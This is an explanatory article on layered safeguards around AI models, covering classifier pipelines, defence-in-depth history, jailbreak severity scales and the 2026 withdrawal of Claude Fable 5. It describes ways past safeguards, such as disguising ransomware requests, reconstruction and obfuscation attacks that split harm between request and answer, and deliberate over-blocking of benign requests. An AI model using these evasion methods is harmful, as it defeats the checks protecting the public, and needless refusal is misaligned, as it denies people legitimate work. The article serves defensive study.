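# Layered Safeguards for AI Systems: Modular Design and End-to-End Testing

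## Pipelines, modules and end-to-end tests

A safeguard is any measure that makes a harmful outcome from an AI system less likely. Developers place several safeguards, called layers, around a model so that if one fails to stop a harm, another still may. The model and all the layers that a request and its answer pass through make up the pipeline. Developers use layered safeguards mainly with large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then write answers or computer code on request. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers as adopting this approach to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails. They combine measures from the model's training, its deployment and the monitoring of its use.

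A module is a part of a pipeline with a defined job and interface, which engineers can test or replace without changing the rest. David Parnas developed this principle for ordinary software in the early 1970s. A component test checks one layer on its own, while an end-to-end test checks the assembled system, from the request to the final effect. Anyone who builds or evaluates a pipeline needs both kinds of test because their results can disagree. For example, a filter on incoming requests may catch nearly everything in a component test, but the pipeline may still fail because an older route to the model bypasses the filter.

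### Two requests on their way through

Suppose two people write to a model with strong programming skills. One wants a program that will lock up a company's files until the company pays a ransom. The other pastes in code with a known security flaw and wants it repaired. In its published lists of what the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 should stop, Anthropic prohibits ransomware and classes the repair of simple or already identified flaws as benign. The following arrangement of safeguards is typical, though real pipelines differ in their layers and the order of those layers.

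Account checks happen before the user makes any request. They give the developer a name, a means of payment and perhaps a history, but not what the person will ask for. The developer can use this information to refuse someone access or vary what they may use. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic described exempting some users from certain classifiers after staff manually reviewed each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security. An extortionist with an ordinary account and a valid card looks much like the programmer at this stage, so both are let through.

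The input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, comes next and judges only the request. If it rates the request as too risky, the pipeline can block it or take a milder step. Fable 5's pipeline notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes another option, adding instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation) to steer the answer. This stage should stop a plain request for ransomware. The extortionist may then try a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a system's safeguards, for example by making the job look like routine office software. The classifier may also flag the programmer's request by mistake, because honest security work and attacks use similar terms.

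The protected model receives whatever the input classifier lets through, along with the rest of the conversation. Its developer has trained it to decline dangerous requests, so it can refuse or help with only part of the task. It is also the only layer that has to do what users ask, and a model that is good at finding a sensible reading of an odd request may find one for the extortionist's request. Suppose it does, and writes the extortionist's program as well as repairing the programmer's code.

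An output classifier then evaluates the answer alone and can withhold it or cut it off. Because the classifier receives only what the model wrote, the disguise in the extortionist's request does not affect it directly. But without the context of the request, ransomware may be hard to distinguish from backup software, which can also contain code that encrypts every file on a disk.

Last, people and programs review the logs. They can compare many requests over days or weeks, which no earlier layer in this pipeline can do, so they may detect someone who has split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces. They can then close the account and retrain the classifiers, but they cannot take back an answer. Anthropic's 2025 report adds two sources of information outside the logs: researchers who are rewarded for reporting jailbreaks, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets for new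 ones.

### Two kinds of error

A pipeline can fail by letting harm through or by blocking a harmless request. Testers measure the first kind of failure with the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result. They measure the second with the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the pipeline blocks. Neither rate is very useful alone, since a pipeline that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero.

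Adding a layer makes one of the two errors less likely and the other more likely. The extortionist's ransom program and the programmer's repaired code must both pass every layer that can block them, so a new layer may stop either one.

The launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how far a developer may go in accepting false refusals. Anthropic set the classifiers to block a band of requests that it believed were probably benign. It calls this band a "safety margin" and made it much wider than in any earlier launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered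 a switch to a weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a prompting technique that the safeguards failed to block. It got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. It gives no figure for the increase. Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker public models could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. If so, the new classifier added little direct protection despite the extra false refusals, though it was also part of the company's response to a US government order that had led Anthropic to take the model offline.

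For a given classifier, a stricter threshold lets less unsafe content through but causes more false refusals. A better classifier or a better-trained model can reduce both errors. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol both at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals.

### Where the idea of layers comes from

"Defence in depth" began as a military phrase. In the First World War, the French and German armies dug deep networks of trenches and strong points so that an enemy who took the front line would not break through. *Defense in Depth*, by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) historian Thomas Wellock, traces the idea's use in nuclear safety to the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Engineers there spoke of "lines of defense", which ranged from shielding walls and backup cooling to a last-resort shutdown device that would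 have destroyed the reactor to save its operators. The phrase "defence in depth" seems to have entered nuclear safety in 1958, also at Hanford, and in 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors.

By the 1990s the idea had a formal structure, with five levels set out in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). Conservative design keeps abnormal operation rare, and control systems catch it when it occurs. Engineered safety systems handle the accidents that designers planned for, accident management limits severe ones, and emergency response outside the plant reduces the harm from a radioactive release. Fire protection follows the same logic. Under the NRC's *Defense-In-Depth*, plants should prevent fires, put out those that start, and be able to shut the reactor down safely if a fire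 keeps burning. According to the IAEA report, having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant while one of them is missing.

Mary Drouin (2016) of the NRC, writing in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, describes three properties that the layers should have. Redundancy means having several components for one job, such as several pumps. Independence means the pumps have separate pipes and stand in separate compartments. Diversity means they work differently, some by electric motor and some by steam. Redundancy alone is worth much less for AI safeguards than for pumps, because two identical pumps seldom wear out at the same moment, but two copies of one classifier will make the same mistake on the same request.

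The best-known picture of layered defence comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reports that it took about ten years to reach its final form, with direct influence from John Wreathall. In the version in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), each defence is a slice of Swiss cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm; an accident happens when holes in many slices momentarily line up. Reason traces the holes to active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and to latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers built in and that may lie dormant for years. In an AI pipeline, dismissing a correct alarm would be an active failure by a reviewer, while a classifier trained only on English examples would have a latent condition.

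While Reason wrote about accidents, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote about intruders. The eight design principles in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, were meant for computers with many users but fit AI safeguards closely. One principle, "separation of privilege", recommends locks that need two keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open them. Another is that every access should be checked, a rule that the forgotten older route to a model would break. Access should also depend on a reason to permit it rather than on the absence of a reason to refuse, and Anthropic's safety margin reflects similar caution. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise against mechanisms that all users share and depend on. They were concerned about leaks between users, but the advice also applies to safeguard layers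 that share a part, because a fault in that part can weaken all of them.

They point out that flaws in a protection mechanism do not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try to get in where they should not. Months of quiet operation are therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works. They also note that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative goal, which is hard to prove because the designer would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

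### Attackers and common causes

Reason's Swiss cheese model has become a standard picture for AI as well. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article about the *International AI Safety Report*, uses a Swiss cheese diagram to illustrate layered safeguards. The model does not transfer straightforwardly to AI. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005), the physician Thomas Perneger points out that it draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. On his reading, holes open and close by chance, and harm follows when they happen to align.

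An attacker who wants ransomware can try a hundred phrasings, then reuse and share the ones that get through the pipeline. A filter that misses one harmful request in a thousand in ordinary traffic may miss every request from someone who has found a phrasing that works. Saltzer and Schroeder's "work factor" suits this situation better than a miss rate, because it compares the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Anthropic makes a similar claim when it says that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks take a great deal of effort, while conceding that no model is likely ever to be fully proof against them. But Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that designers often cannot calculate the work factor, because the attacker succeeds by finding a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take.

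A system with many safeguards can also fail because a single cause disables several of them at once. On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to a cable seal while using a lit candle to check for air leaks, according to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). The fire spread through the room below the control room, where cables for the safety systems ran together with cables for their backups. Lochbaum, who later worked at the plant, writes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016) that the fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and most of those of a second. Operators kept the first reactor cool with a makeshift arrangement around a pump that was not emergency equipment. Nuclear Engineering International notes that the damage to both redundant sets of safety equipment was unexpected.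 In 1980 the NRC adopted rules requiring plants to keep the cables of safety equipment apart from those of its backups, or to wrap one set in fire-resistant material.

Reason's own example of Chernobyl also fits the chance version of his model poorly. The operators switched off successive safety systems, so the same people opened holes in several slices. In AI pipelines, the common cause may be less visible than a fire. Two classifiers may have learned from the same examples, or a language may have been missing from both the classifiers' training and the model's safety training. Engineers call it correlated failure when two layers fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

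In the Swiss cheese model, adding a slice and plugging a hole are separate decisions, and plugging a hole requires someone to find it first. The model is usually used to argue that more slices mean more safety. But when Perneger surveyed 85 health-care quality professionals who said they knew the model well, 89% chose plugging a hole as a way to make a system safer and only 32% chose adding a slice, though they could choose both. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, and hospitals differ from AI companies.

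### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

Engineers use "end-to-end" to describe both a kind of test and a kind of design. An end-to-end test of the pipeline above would start with an ordinary account, send the extortionist's request by the route a customer would use, and check whether a working program comes back. If the system is an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending email or making payments, the test also has to check those actions, because a harmless-looking reply can accompany a harmful payment.

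An end-to-end design uses a single learned network in place of separate parts. The usual example is the self-driving car. In a modular design, one part detects objects, another predicts how they will move and a third plans a path. An end-to-end design trains one network to turn camera images into steering and braking. Testers can run end-to-end tests on either design, but they have little alternative with the single network because it lacks the interfaces where they would attach component tests. The claim that a company has "tested its system end to end" is therefore unrelated to the claim that it has "built an end-to-end system". From here on, "end-to-end" refers to the test unless the text speaks of a learned network.

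## Deciding what the pipeline must stop

An end-to-end test produces an answer or an action, and the tester must judge whether it counts as a failure. Testers cannot calculate an attack success rate until they decide which results are harmful. When Amazon researchers bypassed some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic and the US government drew opposite conclusions, largely because they had no shared definition of failure.

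A developer can avoid much of this trouble by deciding four things before choosing any layers: who the attacker is and what they can already do without the model, which outputs count as harm, how many harmless requests the pipeline may block, and how much cost and delay it may add. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report summarizes the threat model (the likely attackers and the harm they could do) before presenting the plan for the safeguards.

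### The attacker and the baseline

The developer has to state which people the pipeline should stop, because an attacker with months to spend and money to gain will find weaknesses that a curious user never will. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it expected people who could profit from cyberattacks to try to get round its safeguards. In biology, it was concerned about well-resourced malicious actors. It expected some universal jailbreaks to remain possible, so it aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it could detect and stop them before attackers used them at scale. Under that goal, one successful jailbreak does not prove that the safeguards failed unless the tester also shows that it took little time and money to find or that monitoring missed it.

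The developer also needs a baseline of what the attacker can do without the model. Anthropic wants to prevent "uplift", which is help with serious harm that the attacker could not have got elsewhere, such as from a search engine. One of Fable 5's rules depends on this baseline. Anthropic aims to stop the model from finding a software vulnerability only if other widely available models cannot easily find it. It reasons that if many models can find a flaw, attackers gain little from one more, while defenders gain the chance to fix it.

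The rule is sensible but hard to apply. A classifier cannot determine from code alone whether a rival model would have found the flaw in it, and the right answer can change whenever another company releases a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes thresholds for extreme cyber risk as inherently difficult to set, partly because a capability that is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice later. The rule also makes each developer's standard depend on how cautious its competitors are. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the same output from every other model gives attackers less uplift.

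### Which outputs count as harm

Security work is hard to sort into harmful and harmless because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Anthropic divides it into four categories and specifies what Fable 5's classifiers should do with each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from antivirus software | Block everything |
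| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to assess its security), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), finding flaws that other models cannot easily find | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
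| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

The prohibited category includes some things defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an attack can evade their own monitoring. Anthropic prohibits them anyway because they help attackers far more than they help defenders and often appear in real attacks.

In high-risk dual use, whether an activity is a crime or legitimate work depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A classifier that reads the request cannot check either. Anthropic handles part of the problem by restricting access. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, and the company launched it only for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Answering a given request can therefore be a failure for Fable 5 but normal service for Mythos 5.

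A specification also needs to list what the safeguards do not cover. Anthropic's cyber classifiers are not meant to stop game cheating, captcha solving, or scams that involve no malware, though separate classifiers cover some of these topics. Anthropic also does not try to prevent people from extracting Fable 5's system prompt, because it publishes its system prompts.

These exclusions mattered shortly after the launch, when a hacker who posts as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5. The hacker released what was allegedly the model's system prompt, along with screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. It said that the hacker had coaxed the model into continuing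 after it refused, but had not disabled the separate classifiers. Anthropic defines a true jailbreak as one that gets past the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with a high-risk activity. The hacker had succeeded under a looser definition that counts any answer after a refusal as a jailbreak.

### Harmless requests, cost and delay

As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless. This band overlaps considerably with the low-risk dual-use category, which Anthropic does not consider highly concerning. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer and each mistake does less harm.

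At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts correct blocks as well as mistakes and divides by all sessions, including those unrelated to any sensitive subject, so it is not a false refusal rate. If security work made up 2% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, those interruptions would add only two percentage points to the overall figure. A more useful specification would set a separate limit for each group of users that the safeguards are likely to affect. In Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), for example, a security practitioner describes asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and finding that the classifiers had switched the conversation to Opus 4.8.

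The remaining limits are cost and delay. Every classifier uses computing power, and one that must finish before the user sees anything also slows the answer. Anthropic charges the same price for Fable 5 as for Mythos 5, so customers do not pay extra for the additional safeguards. However, Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that it can investigate new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it acknowledges that this policy harms its relations with customers.

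Anthropic also accepted more false refusals, particularly in biology, so that it could release earlier. The launch post gives no limit on how long the safeguards may delay an answer. A developer should set one before comparing designs, because a very accurate classifier may still be useless in a live conversation if it takes ten seconds.

### Grading a jailbreak

The four categories help determine whether the pipeline should have blocked a request, but not how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin; narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour; and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of such behaviours. After Fable 5's return, it also published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had been working on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale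 runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
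- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software, in December 2021, the month it became public. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then, so capability gain would be high. The other scores would depend on the technique. Breadth would be zero if the technique worked only on this flaw, and discoverability would be zero if the technique had taken months of specialist work and its finder had kept it confidential. The total might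 then look modest for such an important flaw. The assessors could raise it, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software as a reason to do so even when the technique is narrow.

If someone used the same jailbreak today, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The level would be CJS-0, even if the technique were public and took no skill, although the model did the same thing in both cases. At the other end of the scale, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

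Resilient Cyber considers the four axes a solid start but argues that they omit where the model is running. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's live systems. The newsletter compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Organisations relied on CVSS scores for years to decide what to fix first, although a base score does not show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The newsletter also questions whether companies should maintain the scale that rates their own models' failures, and would prefer that an independent standards body maintain it.

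Other schemes start from the model's output. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, part of a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, describes tests that check an answer for particular harmful content and sets a passing score of 70% for submissions. Their verdicts are easier to reproduce than judgements about uplift, but an answer could pass by repeating information already available in a library.

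### Release, withdrawal and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses) had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. One outside partner sent the model harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests.

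Anthropic also reported in the launch post that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak during a brief initial testing window. It did not say how far the institute got. Three days later, in the statement on the government's order, Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both accounts can be true, but the later one omits the institute's progress.

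The definition of "universal" makes the result harder to interpret. The launch post describes a universal jailbreak as one that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's bug bounty page defines it as a general technique that reliably gets prohibited answers whatever the request. Neither definition includes a minimum success rate, so a technique that worked on half of requests might or might not qualify.

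Several news outlets reported that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. Jassy also expressed concern about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, according to Fortune (2026). Officials then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The NSA replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

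The next day, officials spent hours on calls trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that placed the models under export controls. The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

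Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all matched Fable 5's results. Even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the demonstration of an attack.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the company wanted to prove that it had already resolved the problem, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, found the changes insufficient, and Anthropic had to make more. The company worked closely with the government to train its new classifier for the Amazon technique. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

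Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's account unless CAISI thought the original safeguards were strong in general but inadequate against this technique.

### The dispute over failure

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public statement of the government's position. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes Sacks describing a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls when Amodei refused. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies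 had found a workaround that opened the underlying model's full cyber abilities. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic's own decisions give this position some support. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the company had judged the model too dangerous for general release without safeguards. If people can easily bypass those safeguards, the public has access to something close to the version Anthropic withheld. On this view, it matters little that the first people to bypass them found only minor flaws, since an attacker might go on to look for serious ones.

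Anthropic answered that the pipeline had worked roughly as intended. The company had predicted that some narrow jailbreaks would succeed, and had relied on their narrowness, the difficulty of finding broader ones and monitoring to limit the harm. The technique had exposed only a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities. In its statement, the company argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially force developers to stop releasing new ones. A source close to Anthropic also denied to FOX Business that the company had ever refused to fix a problem. The two sides disagree about the release itself as well. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complains that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, while the company says that the government had explicitly approved the release.

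Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and sided with Anthropic. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the researchers had tested only known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted flaws. In remarks that Willison (2026) quotes, she argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. IAPP reported that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

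The evidence favours Anthropic on the flaws that Amazon tested. It is weaker on what else the technique could do, because tests on known and planted flaws cannot show whether the same prompts would also have unlocked abilities that only Mythos 5 has. To find out, testers would need to try the technique on unpatched software that Mythos 5 can exploit and weaker models cannot. Officials say the government ran its own tests, but their public accounts omit the results.

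Even with perfect evidence, the verdict would depend on the definition:

| Definition of failure | Did the Amazon technique meet it? |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 does something that its safeguards normally block | Yes, though Anthropic places the behaviour within the safety margin |
| An attacker gains an ability that other public models do not offer | No, in Anthropic's tests of the reported flaws |
| One technique unlocks a wide range of harmful cyber tasks | Disputed: FOX Business reported full access to the model's cyber abilities, and Anthropic called the technique narrow |

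The security expert Bruce Schneier appears to use something like the first definition, since *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) says simply that people had got past the restriction on cyberattacks within days. Anthropic used the second and third. Its published categories do not fully settle the case either. They class finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk dual use, and writing exploits as high-risk work that the classifiers should block. The Amazon researchers got the model to do both. Anthropic called the result a borderline case of routine defensive work, but it published the detailed categories only after the model's return, too late for them to serve as an agreed standard in June.

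The draft severity scale would have let the two sides describe the technique in the same terms, but they would probably still have scored it differently. Anthropic's evidence puts the technique at or near CJS-0, whereas an official who believed it opened the model's full cyber abilities would have scored its capability gain and breadth much higher. The scale also does not specify the level at which a developer should take a model offline. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but in June the government was demanding that it withdraw the model.

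## Choosing and arranging the layers

After deciding what its pipeline must stop and how much expense, delay and false refusal to accept, a developer still has to choose the layers and connect them. What a layer can detect depends first on the information it receives. A classifier that receives only half of a conversation will miss harm that is apparent only from both halves, however well trained it is. The connections between layers also matter. Anthropic reduced the computation used by one set of classifiers about fortyfold, mostly by changing which classifier handled which traffic, and red teams found serious weaknesses less often in the new version than in the old one.

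### What each layer has to work with

| Layer | Information it uses | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | The user's identity, organisation and stated purpose | Staff time for each review, almost nothing per request | Someone steals or misuses a trusted account |
| Refusal training | The whole conversation | Training, but nothing extra per request | The model takes a disguised request at face value |
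| Input classifier | The request | A second model processes every request | The harm becomes clear only in the answer |
| Output classifier | The answer | A second model processes every answer | The answer looks harmless without the request |
| Exchange classifier | The request and the answer | A capable second model follows both | The user spreads the harm over many conversations |
| Activation probe | The protected model's internal activations | Close to nothing | It flags harmless technical work, and needs retraining for each new model |
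| Account-level monitoring | Many conversations from one account | Storage, computing and staff time | It reacts after the user has the answer |

Not every developer can use every safeguard in the table. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) separates safeguards inside the model from safeguards in the system around it, and notes that classifiers and user monitoring may also suit companies that build products on another developer's model. A company that only rents access to a model usually cannot retrain it or read its activations, so it cannot use refusal training or probes.

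Refusal training takes less compute to run than any other layer, but it is hard to adjust without side effects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores from 0 to 1 for the model's behaviour in biology without classifiers. On the most severe requests, the safety score rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 for Astra. On harmless requests, the score for not refusing fell from 0.989 to 0.978. If those scores are shares of requests, wrongful refusals in biology doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2% of the harmless requests tested. In OpenAI's general tests, however, Astra refuses less often than its predecessor.

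A new version of a model can also stop refusing requests that earlier versions refused. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's next flagship before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant with the classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, though earlier models had refused them in the same setup. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The variants with full production safeguards had refused all along, so a tester who tried only the finished product would have missed the problem. OpenAI's own summary of the release, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports that jailbreak resistance had regressed and that the company adjusted the models' refusal boundaries in response.

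A pipeline can behave very differently depending on who is asking. OpenAI offers some vetted security organisations a configuration called Daybreak Blue. In its tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. In a broader test of arbitrary cyber tasks, the vetted configuration still fully completed only 3.5% of requests. OpenAI also monitors vetted users, and it lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.

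The same information can make a pipeline stricter. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. Account-level monitoring can therefore change how the model answers the next request, as well as lead to account closures after misuse.

A late reaction is more useful against some harms than others. For biological weapons, OpenAI reasons that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It therefore worries less about one answer slipping past one layer, and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to wear the attacker down. That reasoning seems weaker for cyberattacks, where a single working exploit may be all the attacker lacks. OpenAI does track individual failures that would enable an important step in a severe attack.

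### Series, cascade and ensemble

When layers run in series, any one of them can block traffic on its own. In a cascade, the first layer uses little compute and screens all traffic. It passes only suspicious cases to a second layer, which uses more compute and decides whether to block them. An ensemble combines the scores of several layers and blocks if the combined score is high enough.

The differences show up when two layers disagree. Suppose each layer outputs a logit, a score that is zero when harm is as likely as not, positive when it is more likely, and negative when it is less likely. The pipeline blocks anything with a final score above zero. In the cascade, the layer that uses less compute escalates anything it scores above −2, and the other layer's score then determines the result. The ensemble averages the two scores.

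| Cheap layer | Costly layer | Series | Cascade | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | Block | Allow | Block |
| +1 | −3 | Block | Allow | Allow |
| −1 | +3 | Block | Block | Block |
| −3 | +4 | Block | Allow | Block |

The series blocks all four exchanges, including any that the low-compute layer flagged by mistake. The cascade corrects that layer's false alarms, but it lets the last exchange through because the high-compute layer never receives it. A low escalation threshold reduces that risk, and it is practical because escalating an exchange uses some computing power but does not refuse anybody. The ensemble takes into account how strong each layer's score is, so a strong score from one layer can outweigh a weak score from another.

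Series and ensemble arrangements run every layer on nearly all traffic, while a cascade runs its compute-intensive layer only on the traffic that earlier layers escalate. Most pipelines mix the three. The model's own refusals are always in series with the layers around it, because an answer the model declines to write never reaches the user, even if the classifiers would have allowed it.

### Harm divided between request and answer

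Anthropic has arranged its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons content in several ways over time and has published tests of each arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model generates requests and answers that match the list, and the classifiers learn from those synthetic examples, so Anthropic can change what they block by editing the list and retraining.

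The 2025 design put an input classifier and an output classifier in series, each meant to compensate for the other's weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block requests to set up a code or otherwise make the answer unreadable on its own.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two classes of attack that got past this pair of classifiers. A reconstruction attack scatters a harmful request through harmless material and has the model put it back together. An obfuscation attack leads the model to answer in disguised terms that may be meaningless without the request. Attackers could combine the two so that the request looked harmless to the input classifier and the answer to the output classifier. Stricter thresholds would not have helped much, because the evidence of harm lay in the relation between the request and the answer,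 and neither classifier received both.

Such attacks also make the model less capable. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 answer GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in the formats that two of the attacks require. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker who uses these formats is therefore likely to get less reliable instructions. But the drop differed a good deal between the two attacks, which suggests that a patient attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

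Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then checks the answer in the context of that request, a batch of words at a time as the model writes it. The existing input classifier worked well in this role, so Anthropic did not need a new training method. The change increased the compute needed to run the safeguards by about 50%, because the larger model that had screened requests now had to process the answers too.

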